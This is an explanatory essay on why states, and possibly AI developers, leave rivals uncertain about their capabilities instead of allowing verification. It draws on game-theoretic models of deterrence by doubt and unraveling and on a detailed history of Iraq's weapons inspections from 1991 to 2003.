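# Deliberate ambiguity about military and AI capabilities, and why states and developers may prefer it to verified transparency

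## What deliberate ambiguity is, and when silence can protect

Deliberate ambiguity is a policy of leaving rivals uncertain about one's capabilities when one could prove the truth. Governments have mostly practiced it with weapons. In the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but its leaders would not dispel the suspicion that it did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though most of the world assumes it does. The alternative, verified transparency, means disclosing a capability or its absence in a form that a rival can check for itself or through a trusted inspector. Governments and companies now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased models.

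Deliberate ambiguity concerns information that its holder could prove to others but chooses not to show. Economists call information that can be proved in this way hard, and information that cannot be proved soft. The number of warheads in a bunker is hard information because an inspector can count them, while what a leader intends to do with them is soft.

### What it is not

Deliberate ambiguity requires a rival who knows that a capability may exist but cannot determine whether it does. Ordinary secrecy works best when the rival never considers the possibility. For example, the Allies secretly built mobile harbors before the Normandy landings of 1944, a case discussed in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015), and the secret helped them only while German planners did not anticipate it. Ambiguity also differs from bluffing, which requires the rival to believe a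 false claim. In 1943 the Allies staged an elaborate deception to persuade German commanders that a large army was ready to attack Greece, when the real target was Sicily. A government that practices ambiguity needs only to create doubt, which it can often do by refusing verification. When nearly everyone believes that a capability exists but the government never officially confirms it, as in Israel, the term is opacity.

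A state can also be ambiguous about its intentions, leaving open what it would do with forces that nobody doubts it has. Under the US policy of "calculated ambiguity", which Costlow (2021) describes and defends in *Believe It or Not*, Washington would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" and leaves its adversaries to guess which circumstances those are. The strategy review awaited in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) could change that policy. Washington has also declined for decades to say whether it would fight a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes that ambiguity as slipping away, although the US ambassador to China says in The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official* that President Trump has made no change.

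Deliberate ambiguity covers what a holder knows and withholds, not uncertainty that the holder shares. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) distinguishes private information, which one side has and the other lacks, from the complexity of war, which can lead analysts with identical facts to different forecasts. Both were present in Japan in 1904. Its leaders knew far more than the Russians did about the quality of the Japanese army and withheld that knowledge. But their own chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, and nobody in Tokyo could have proved how the war would go. This distinction matters in practice for any new technology whose owners have not yet found out what it can do.

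### Why proof looks like a remedy

Ambiguity has a bad reputation among theorists of war, and Fearon's argument explains why. Fighting is costly, so two governments that agreed on the likely outcome of a war would do better to divide the stakes accordingly. Suppose they are disputing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. If both think the odds are even, each values war at $30, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Disagreement about relative strength can therefore prevent a settlement that both would prefer to war. Governments can't resolve this disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because both have an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state gains concessions by sounding strong, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. Verification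 is the proposed remedy because an inspector's count does not depend on the word of the government that benefits from the claim.

Lindsey gives an example from the American Civil War in which revealing military strength led to a surrender without another battle. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded the small Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already received several demands for surrender, each with claims of overwhelming force, and had beaten off the attack that followed one of them, so he saw no reason to believe the next. The Confederate general Simon Buckner then let him ride along the besieging lines and count the artillery positions. Wilder concluded that his position was hopeless and surrendered.

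Proof of strength would not remove Fearon's other main cause of war, the commitment problem. Two states may agree about their relative power and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance shifts. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to a race toward artificial superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment. If that is right, verifying who has which AI system would address the smaller part of the danger, unless it also helped to enforce a deal.

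### Four motives for leaving the doubt in place

If Buckner's solution is so cheap, it is odd that governments refuse it so often. Four motives could account for their refusals.

The best-known purpose of deliberate ambiguity is to deter by doubt, which means discouraging an attack by leaving the attacker unsure whether the target is armed. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, trace the phrase "deterrence by doubt" to General Hamdani, a commander in Iraq's Republican Guard, who used it to describe Saddam Hussein's policy on weapons of mass destruction. The economist Joel Sobel had already modeled the idea in a 1992 chapter, *How (and When) to Communicate to Enemies*, which treats each country's military strength as fixed. As Baliga and Sjöström (2008) summarize the result in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, weak countries benefit from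 ambiguity because it protects them, and strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak.

States that do have the weapon may stay silent to avoid provoking others. Declaring an arsenal may bring sanctions, push neighbors into an arms race or draw a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Baliga and Sjöström cite a North Korean vice minister who told visiting American scientists that a report confirming his country's nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against it. Silence weakens deterrence somewhat, since a few enemies may wrongly guess that the state lacks the weapon, but it avoids the pressure to respond that an announcement would put on foreign leaders.

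A clandestine capability loses much of its effect once the adversary knows of it and can respond, so its owner has to keep it hidden to use it. The standard illustration is Fearon's account of how the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904. Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them with an early offensive. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim that Japan's army was good, and the Japanese government could not explain how it meant to win without making victory less likely.

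The remaining motive is to keep intelligence from a rival. An inspector who comes to answer one question also sees other things. Wilder wanted to know whether resistance was hopeless, and he came away with a count of the enemy's artillery positions. That hardly mattered to the Confederates, who had 24,000 men around the town, but a besieger with a smaller advantage would have given the defenders useful intelligence. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring strong enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the monitored side. Partial disclosure is meant to avoid this by having verification answer only an agreed question, often with yes or no.

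These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside. A government that turns inspectors away to protect its secrets behaves the same way as one that turns them away because its bunkers are empty. When strong and weak parties act alike, so that an observer cannot distinguish them, their behavior is called pooling. Whether pooling protects anyone depends on how an attacker interprets it.

### A worked example

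Suppose an attacker gains 4 by attacking an unarmed target, loses 6 by attacking an armed one, and gets nothing if it holds back. Let *p* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the target is armed. The expected gain from attacking is then 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.4. The attacker therefore holds back whenever *p* exceeds 0.4.

Now suppose half of all such targets have weapons and none of them reveals anything. An attack brings 4 half of the time and −6 the other half, an average of −1, so the attacker leaves every target alone. The unarmed half are as safe as if they had weapons, without paying for any. If inspectors reveal which targets are unarmed, the attacker can attack only those and gain 4 from each, which raises its average gain across all targets from 0 to 2. The armed targets are unaffected, since they are not attacked in either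 case. This is a simple version of Sobel's result, with the attacker as the strong country that dislikes ambiguity.

The protection depends on the share of targets that are armed. If only three in ten are, the expected gain is 1 and the attacker strikes every target. Benson and Wen point out that a government protected by doubt about whether it is armed has little reason to pay for weapons. Once its rivals realize this, they stop expecting it to arm and the doubt disappears. Some states must therefore arm for doubt to protect the others. Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which refusing inspections can leave both sides better off, covers this decision to arm.

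Benson and Wen think the benefits of ambiguity are rare. Their model has only a limited range of costs and threats in which ambiguity deters an attack and leaves both sides at least as well off as inspections would. Outside that range, it can lead to arming and war. They also point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits members without nuclear weapons to inspections. By their count in 2012, 190 countries had signed it and four (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) remained outside. Most governments are therefore willing to be transparent, but this is weaker evidence against deterrence by doubt than it seems, because many of the signatories probably had no enemy whom a rumor of nuclear weapons would have deterred, and so gave up nothing by proving that they were unarmed.

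### How silence comes to mean weakness

The example's weak point is that armed targets neither gain nor lose by proving that they are armed. Suppose that some attackers are greedier and would gain 8 from an unarmed target while still losing 6 to an armed one. With half of the targets armed, their expected gain is 4 − 3 = 1, so they attack despite the doubt, and armed targets end up in wars that proof would have prevented. The armed now have good reason to let inspectors in. Once they do, both the greedy attackers and the cautious ones, who would gain only 4, can tell that every target still refusing is unarmed. Where strength comes in many degrees, the process takes longer but has the same result. The strongest prove their strength, which lowers the average strength of those who stay silent. The next strongest no longer want to be judged by that average, so they prove theirs too, and so on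 down to the weakest. Economists call this collapse of pooling unraveling, and Baliga and Sjöström cite Sanford Grossman's 1981 work on product warranties as an early model of it. Lindsey applies the argument to war, saying that if states could credibly reveal strength, the strong would do so, and "failing to demonstrate strength would signal their weakness."

Deterrence by doubt cannot by itself keep armed countries from revealing their weapons, because it gives only weak countries a reason to stay silent. Yet Baliga and Sjöström note that ambiguity requires countries that have weapons to keep quiet about them sometimes. These countries have several reasons to speak. Proof of strength wins concessions and deters greedy attackers, and it may also bring prestige at home and abroad. Baliga and Sjöström leave prestige out of their model because, they argue, ambiguity would not survive if prestige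 mattered too much.

In Lindsey's model, a state may have reason to conceal its strength even when proof is free and fully believable. An enemy that does not know the state's real options may prepare for the wrong attack, and revealing them would lose this advantage. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the state would win half the time against an informed enemy. If it reveals its strength, the two sides settle and its share is worth 0.5. If the enemy's ignorance would raise the state's chance of winning to 0.7, keeping quiet and fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the state keeps quiet. Under such conditions strong and weak states both conceal, and an observer can no longer infer weakness from silence. However, the benefit of this silence comes from fighting, and in the model war can follow whether the enemy underestimates or overestimates the state.

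*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) likewise finds that a strong state may pose as weak before a war to gain surprise. But Lindsey points out that Slantchev assumes the state cannot credibly prove its strength without sacrificing something, and that it would do better to prove its strength if it could do so without a sacrifice. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about deliberate ambiguity, because it doesn't show what a strong state would do if inspectors could verify its strength.

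Baliga and Sjöström offer a reason for ambiguity that is closer to the wish to avoid provocation. A state that proves it has weapons may convince its rival that it is also reckless enough to pass them to terrorists. An inspector can confirm that the weapons exist, which is hard information, but can't dispel the suspicion of recklessness, because whether a state is reckless is soft information.

Lasting ambiguity therefore needs a reason for silence that would still hold if the state had everything its rivals feared, because the weak gain from doubt only if the strong also stay silent. The strong might do so to avoid provocation, keep a capability usable or deny a rival intelligence, but a weak government can cite the same reasons as an excuse. To test any case, from Iraq's missing weapons to unreleased AI models, we can ask why the same government or company would still say nothing if it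 had the capability and could prove it.

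## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: doubt about weapons that no longer existed

For years after the 2003 invasion, Iraq was the standard example of deterrence by doubt. In the usual telling, Saddam Hussein let the world suspect that he still had weapons of mass destruction because he feared Iran. Historians have since read the regime's records, and several think he had other reasons for turning inspectors away.

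### From the Gulf War to the invasion

Iraq used chemical weapons extensively in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. By January 1991 it had also loaded biological agents into missile warheads and bombs and was within a few years of producing a nuclear weapon, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the volume on Saddam's aims by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part. Iraq could not freely export oil again until it complied.

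Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid its biological and nuclear programs. When the inspections proved more thorough than Saddam had expected, he ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the arms industry, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret in July 1991. Iraq did not document the destruction. One of Saddam's advisers, Amir al-Sa'adi, later ranked this decision with the invasion of Kuwait for the harm it did to Iraq. Inspectors could not count warheads that no longer existed, and there were no records to check instead, so Iraq had turned verifiable ("hard") information about its weapons into something much closer to unverifiable ("soft") information.

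The concealment continued until August 1995, when Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan. Officials feared that he would tell the UN about a hidden store of weapons documents. Soldiers spent nearly two days burning about a quarter of them, until someone thought of blaming Husayn Kamil for the rest. They trucked the remaining boxes to his chicken farm, and the government invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to see what it claimed to have found. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had just thrown dirt over them. The documents were real and revealed a great deal, but they also proved that Iraq had been deceiving the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM began to search for documents instead of weapons, at sites connected with the regime's most senior members.

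By then Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks left. In 1996 it destroyed its remaining biological weapons facilities under UN supervision. But disputes over inspectors' access to the presidential palaces and security agencies worsened, and in 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December.

No UN weapons inspectors worked in the country for almost four years. They returned in late 2002, after the Security Council had demanded access to every site and a new declaration of Iraq's weapons. Iraq submitted the declaration in December, and the US and British governments rejected it. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) called it the most accurate compilation of data on the Iraqi programs then available. The invasion began on March 20, 2003. The Survey Group later found no stockpiles.

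### Doubt as a message to Iran

Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had deterred the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. All his senior officials regarded Iran as the main enemy in the region. The Survey Group concluded that he tried to disarm far enough to end the sanctions while still appearing to be armed, and that the regime "never resolved the contradiction".

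The FBI's interviews with Saddam in 2004, after his capture, seemed to confirm this. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) published the records of 20 formal interviews and several conversations, most of them led by the agent George Piro. The press took the records as a confession, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Why Saddam Hussein lied about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2009) reported that he had encouraged the belief in Iraqi weapons because he feared looking weak to Iran. Kessler's *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest* gave the same account and added that Saddam felt threatened enough to consider a security agreement with the United States.

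This explanation has since lost support. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, points out that one of Piro's main tasks was to find out why US assessments had been wrong. By his account, Saddam let slip after weeks of questioning that he feared an Iranian invasion, and Piro took that as the answer. If so, the link between that fear and the doubt about Iraq's weapons came at least partly from Piro. The Iraqi general who coined "deterrence by doubt" also retracted it, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD".

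The regime's archives are stronger evidence against a strategy of deliberate ambiguity. Scholars have found no trace of one in millions of pages of internal records. That absence is significant because Saddam's government taped its high-level meetings almost obsessively. In one closed meeting in the late 1990s, he told the leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw." A study that the US government commissioned after the war had found senior officials who still thought Iraq might have hidden weapons, which suggested that Saddam had left even his inner circle uncertain. The recording of that meeting makes this unlikely, and Helfont thinks some of the generals were trying to clear themselves of responsibility for the regime's crimes.

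The Survey Group's own evidence is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. One of its main witnesses, Ali Hasan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, told interviewers that Saddam did not want to look weak and was hiding that he was deceiving the world. Elsewhere, *Regime Strategic Intent* describes al-Majid as a prime example of an uncooperative detainee, who talked at length but revealed nothing of substance. The volume also records that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders considered Iran a long-term danger but thought the immediate risk was low.

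Helfont's remaining argument is that Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons. This argument is weaker, because Iraq could hardly have claimed weapons that the Security Council had banned, and a denial that nobody can check does not remove doubt. Saddam may well have been glad that Iran was unsure, since the Survey Group reports that he thought the UN's inconclusive findings made Iran hesitate. But there is little evidence that he turned inspectors away to produce that effect.

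### Inspectors as a threat to the regime

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam. The fear was reasonable. Washington was running a covert campaign to help Saddam's domestic opponents, and he survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In 1998 the Iraq Liberation Act made regime change official US policy (RJISSF, *Policy Roundtable II 1*).

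An inspection could therefore endanger Saddam even if there was nothing illegal to find. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them. But he also lived there, and a visit would have revealed how he was guarded. The Special Security Organization posed a worse version of the same problem. It had hidden Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, so inspectors needed to see its offices and question its staff before they could believe that the hiding had stopped. It also guarded Saddam, and Helfont, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, describes it as the regime's most trusted protection against a coup.

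Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from captured tapes on which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. Coe and Vaynman also show that almost every obstructed visit involved a palace or the Special Security Organization. That pattern is harder to interpret, because a government that still had weapons would have hidden them in the same places, and many US officials concluded at the time that Iraq was doing so. Only the failure to find weapons after the war favors reading the pattern as an effort to protect the regime.

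The fear of a coup also does not explain some of Iraq's behavior. Until 1995 Iraq was hiding real programs that it hoped to keep, which was reason enough to mislead inspectors. The fear does not explain the missing records of the 1991 destruction either, because Saddam would have lost nothing by handing them over if they had existed.

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers a different explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*, and those missing records are central to it. She argues that from 1991 to 2003 Iraq's leaders had no good option when deciding how much to reveal. Every new disclosure proved that they had lied before and made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

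After Husayn Kamil fled, Iraq handed over documents and admitted new parts of its programs, and the inspections became more aggressive, which fits this explanation well. The Survey Group, which favored the Iran explanation, also found that Iraq had learned to associate cooperation with more scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. Helfont quotes Saddam telling his advisers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors; which do you want?"

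Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates, which economists call a principal-agent problem. In a talk published by Oxford as a podcast, she uses Iraqi records to trace disputes within the state over what to disclose and what to deny. Fear made the problem worse. In 1997 the minister in charge of the arms industry ordered his employees to sign statements that they had no banned documents or equipment, on pain of death. His scientists gave up rooms full of papers, which went to the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, and the minister never learned what that office did with them. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2010), who accepts the Iran explanation, observes that people were so afraid of Saddam that he could not rely on what they told him about weapons.

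Even honest efforts to comply could look like cheating. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the UN with intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered a site cleaned before inspectors arrived, which he took as evidence of a cover-up. Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried that residue from a program that had ended years earlier would cause a false alarm.

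If Braut-Hegghammer is right, much of the doubt about Iraq was not deliberate ambiguity, because the government could no longer prove the truth. Coe and Vaynman argue that it could have, because inspectors with permanent access to every possible site would have satisfied Washington. They point out that the Survey Group established the facts at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country, with Saddam's ministers in custody and no regime left to protect. Saddam was trying to avoid that level of access. The two explanations therefore support each other. Years of lying had raised the amount of access that outsiders needed before they would believe Iraq, and Saddam's fear of a coup made that amount unacceptable to him.

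### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different pattern of Iraqi resistance to inspections. A leader who wanted to keep Iran unsure would have resisted any inspection likely to be conclusive, wherever it took place, and resisted harder when Iran looked more dangerous. A leader who feared a coup would have accepted inspections of factories and laboratories but resisted them at sites tied to his personal security. A leader who resisted only because he had lost hope of being believed would have cooperated while that might still end the sanctions and stopped once it clearly would not.

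The record fits the last two explanations better. From 1994 until they left in 1998, UN inspectors monitored nearly 200 sites that could have been used for biological weapons, while the serious confrontations were over palaces and security offices. Iraq stopped cooperating after three years of disclosures had brought no relief from sanctions. By then it also needed the UN's approval less, because a program that let it sell oil to buy food and medicine was bringing in about $5 billion a year.

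Nobody offered Saddam equally intrusive inspections by a body that US intelligence could not access, which would have been the clearest test of his motives. If he had accepted, fear of a coup would be the better explanation. A refusal would have suggested that he was worried about Iran or still had something to hide. His decision to readmit inspectors in 2002 is weaker evidence, because by then the threat of invasion could have outweighed any of these motives.

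### One doubt, two audiences

Whatever Saddam intended, doubt about Iraq's weapons gave Iran a reason not to attack and the United States a reason to do so. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) draws this contrast between its own model and Baliga and Sjöström's. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunistic strong state attacks only if the weak state is unarmed, so doubt protects the weak state. In the 2017 model, the strong state wants to attack only if the weak state has the weapon, in order to destroy it.

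The two can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the attacker in the example above, which held back whenever it put the chance that its target was armed above 0.4, is Iran. Suppose also that the United States would lose 20 by going to war and 30 by leaving an armed Iraq alone. It then attacks only if it puts the chance that Iraq is armed above 20/30, or about 0.67. As long as both enemies put the chance between 0.4 and 0.67, neither attacks. Now suppose Americans become more afraid of what an armed Iraq might do, and the expected loss from leaving it alone rises from 30 to 60. The threshold falls to 20/60, or about 0.33, so any estimate high enough to deter Iran now leads the United States to attack.

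The attacks of September 11, 2001 plausibly had this effect on the United States, but Saddam did not see it. He had concluded the 1998 bombing was the worst he could expect from the West, and he thought the Americans would not invade because they feared casualties and already had the military presence they wanted in the Gulf. His ministers urged him to offer official condolences after September 11, but he refused.

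The United States also lacked proof that Iraq was arming, and Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain in *Known Unknowns* why it might attack anyway. If a weak state cannot hide its work on a powerful new weapon, it doesn't start, because starting would bring a preventive attack, and the strong state has no reason to strike. If the work can be hidden, the weak state may be tempted to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The strong state knows this and cannot wait for conclusive evidence, because by then it may be too late. It may therefore strike on suspicion, and sometimes the target will have built nothing. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that preventing a suspected Iraqi nuclear program was the main US motive for the invasion.

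Coe and Vaynman describe the same reasoning inside the US intelligence agencies. The agencies' judgment that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption, since they expected a country so good at concealment to leave few traces. If an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq is armed, and intelligence reports are right three times out of four, a report that Iraq has no weapons only lowers the estimate to 57%. In the example above, that is far more than enough for war after 2001. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, for some values, a state that has built nothing refuses inspection and is attacked even though its enemy's intelligence correctly indicated that it had no bomb. Some governments in the model would rather be attacked than open their facilities, and Jelnov and colleagues think Saddam's was one of these, partly because he expected to survive any war.

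How much the doubt mattered depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration acted mainly against Iraq's suspected weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Coe and Vaynman's claim that full inspections would have prevented the war assumes the security school is right. If the hegemony school is right, proof that Iraq had no such weapons would have removed the main public justification for the war, but perhaps not the motive.

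Iraq also shows that silence does not always come to mean weakness. Unraveling begins when the strong gain by proving their strength. Iraq's weapons were banned, so proof that it had them would have prolonged the sanctions and might have brought on a war. An armed Iraq had every reason to hide its weapons, as Iraq did until 1995, while an unarmed Iraq stood to gain from letting inspectors in. US officials therefore took each refusal of access as a sign of guilt. That inference would have been safe only if an innocent government could prove its innocence and had no reason to fear the inspectors. By the late 1990s Iraq had destroyed much of the proof and Saddam had a great deal to fear, but Coe and Vaynman find that Washington was largely unaware of how much the inspections threatened him.

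## A model in which refusing inspections can leave both sides better off

In Northwestern's *When countries act like companies*, the economist Sandeep Baliga asks whether the United States and Iraq would both have been better off living with the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. His 2008 model with Tomas Sjöström shows how doubt could benefit both a big power and a small power it suspects. A small state that expects inspectors to reveal that it is unarmed has a reason to arm before they come. Without inspections, doubt may protect it well enough that it doesn't arm, which makes the big power less likely to face an armed rival.

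### Players, moves and payoffs

The big power is known to have advanced weapons, and the small power starts with none. Each knows something about itself that the other does not. The small power is either normal or "crazy". In Baliga and Sjöström's usage, a crazy state is rational but values weapons more in peacetime than a normal state does and might share them with terrorists, so the big power suffers more from leaving it armed. Inspectors can verify whether a state is armed, but not whether it is crazy.

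Only the big power knows what it would gain by attacking an unarmed small power. A dove would lose by attacking. An opportunist would gain, but would rather leave an armed small power alone as long as that power is no more likely than average to be crazy. A hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed.

The big power moves first and may send a message, which costs nothing and commits it to nothing. The small power then decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. Once it knows the result, it admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. Finally, the big power attacks or holds back.

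To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed target is equally likely to be any value between −5 and 5. If the target is armed, this gain is reduced by 6. If the big power leaves an armed small power alone, it loses 1 if that state is normal and 10 if it is crazy. One small power in ten is crazy, so the average loss is 1.9. Attacking an armed target is therefore better than leaving it alone only if the gain exceeds 6 − 1.9 = 4.1, which makes half of all big powers doves, 41% opportunists and 9% hawks.

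An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 10, but having weapons reduces that loss by 9.5. A program succeeds half of the time, and a normal state gets no benefit from weapons in peacetime. The expected wartime value of a program is therefore 0.5 × 9.5 = 4.75. Baliga and Sjöström divide the cost of arming by this value to get the normalized cost, so a program that costs 2.185 has a normalized cost of 0.46. If the big power cannot tell whether the small power is armed, arming doesn't change the chance of an attack, and a normal state gains from arming only when that chance is above 0.46.

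### Two equilibria

The model always has an equilibrium with full disclosure and another with full ambiguity. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone.)

Under full disclosure, small powers that succeed in arming admit inspectors, and the big power concludes that any state that refuses inspection is unarmed. The big power attacks an unarmed state unless it is a dove, and an armed state only if it is a hawk. Arming cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 9%, so every small power tries to arm, and half succeed. The overall chance of attack is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.30.

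Under full ambiguity, no state admits inspectors. Crazy states still always try to arm. A normal state gains from arming only if the chance of attack is above 0.46. If all normal states armed, that chance would fall to about 0.30, and if none did, it would be 0.52. In equilibrium, they therefore arm just often enough to keep it at 0.46, which means that big powers with gains above 0.4 attack.

The big power whose gain is exactly 0.4 must be indifferent between attacking and holding back, and this determines *x*, the chance that a normal state tries to arm. Compared with holding back, attacking an armed normal state leaves the big power 6 − 1 = 5 worse off, and attacking an armed crazy one leaves it 10 − 6 = 4 better off. The chance of meeting an armed normal state is 0.9 × 0.5 × *x* = 0.45*x*, and the chance of meeting an armed crazy one is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Indifference requires 0.4 = 5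 × 0.45*x* − 4 × 0.05, so *x* is about 0.27.

| Normalized cost 0.46 | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal state tries to arm | 1 | 0.27 |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Chance of attack | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Normal small power's payoff | −4.71 | −4.60 |
| Dove's payoff | −0.95 | −0.62 |
| Payoff of an opportunist with gain 0.4 | −0.75 | −0.62 |
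| Payoff of a hawk with gain 4.5 | 1.50 | 3.48 |

Baliga and Sjöström explain that a government's decision to build weapons can look random from outside even though it isn't, because each small power may know its own costs while the big power does not. Small powers with low costs arm, and those with high costs don't.

Doves hold back and hawks attack whatever the inspectors report, so both want only for the small power to be unarmed, and ambiguity makes that more likely. Opportunists lose useful information, but in this example the fall in arming more than makes up for it.

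The normal small power gains much less, and its gain comes from spending less on weapons. Its average spending on them falls from 2.19 to 0.58, while its expected loss from attacks rises from 2.52 to 4.02. The saving exceeds the extra damage by 0.11, an improvement of about 2%. Both sides can therefore be better off under ambiguity even though an attack is about 50% more likely.

A crazy small power gains from ambiguity only if it values weapons in peacetime at less than about 0.58, compared with 9.5 in war. If it values them more, the higher chance of attack outweighs the gain. Before a small power learns its type, it still expects to do better under ambiguity as long as that peacetime value is below about 5.8.

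### Why an armed state refuses to prove it

Full ambiguity lasts only if armed small powers also refuse inspections. The unraveling argument implies that they would accept them, because 46% of big powers attack a state that refuses and a state with proven weapons ought to be safer.

Baliga and Sjöström avoid this result by assuming the big power would conclude that a state that proved it had weapons was crazy. No state ever reveals weapons in the ambiguity equilibrium, so the big power would have no past behavior to go by. If it thought the state was crazy, it would be better off attacking whenever its gain was above 6 − 10 = −4, as it is for most doves. Proving it had weapons would therefore raise a state's chance of being attacked from 46% to 90%. As a result, armed and unarmed states both refuse inspectors, and refusal is not a sign of weakness.

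The assumption has some support. Revealing weapons can help a state only if it makes an attack less likely, and a crazy state benefits more from being left in peace with its weapons. It would therefore be more willing to risk revealing them, which gives the big power a reason to suspect that a state offering proof is crazy. This inference passes a demanding version of the formal tests game theorists use to judge whether an inference is reasonable.

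In the example, though, armed states do better by staying silent only if proof of their weapons would convince the big power that they are more likely than not to be crazy (the exact threshold is 51%). Because crazy states always try to arm and normal ones seldom do, 29% of armed states are crazy. If the big power applied that figure to a state that revealed its weapons, the chance of attack would fall to 26%, and armed states would willingly admit inspectors. The stronger inference is hard to reconcile with the result that every type of small power gains. That result requires crazy states to value weapons in peacetime only slightly more than normal ones do, which also gives them only a slightly stronger motive to reveal their weapons.

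The model also assumes that destroying a crazy state's weapons would be worth a war. If the extra losses from attacking an armed state exceeded the harm that a crazy one could do, proof of weapons would always make an attack less likely. Baliga and Sjöström show that full disclosure would then be the only equilibrium.

The model does not determine which equilibrium two countries will reach. Under full disclosure, all small powers try to arm, so other states can't infer a state's type from its having weapons, and they take silence as a sign of weakness. Under full ambiguity, nobody reveals weapons, so revealing them looks alarming. In both equilibria, expectations about what silence means give states a reason to act in ways that confirm those expectations.

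### When every big power prefers doubt

Baliga and Sjöström derive an exact condition under which every type of big power prefers full ambiguity to full disclosure. The hardest to satisfy is the opportunist that is indifferent between attacking and holding back, because inspections would be worth most to it. Let *s* be the chance that a program succeeds, *c* the extra cost of attacking an armed target, *d* the harm from leaving an armed normal state alone, and *m* the average harm from leaving an armed state alone. The condition uses the gain

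*a\** = *s* × *d* × (*c* − *m*) / ((1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *d*).

Every type prefers ambiguity if the normalized cost of arming is greater than the share of big powers whose gain exceeds *a\**. In the example, *a\** = 0.5 × 1 × 4.1 / (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.59, and 44.1% of big powers have a larger gain, so the condition holds when the normalized cost is above 0.441.

The upper limit is 0.479. Above it, arming is so expensive that a normal state would not try it even if it couldn't hide the result, so ambiguity prevents no arming and the usual case for inspections holds. Between the two limits, the actual cost of a program ranges only from about 2.10 to 2.28. Even this range disappears if weapons recover less than about 8.7 of the 10 lost in an attack, instead of the 9.5 assumed here. The example shows that everyone can gain, but it relies on favorable numbers.

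At a normalized cost of 0.42, just below the range, ambiguity still reduces arming, but normal states arm 44% of the time. Opportunists with gains between 0.5 and 1.1, about 6% of all big powers, prefer disclosure because they gain more from learning which targets are safe to attack than from the fall in arming.

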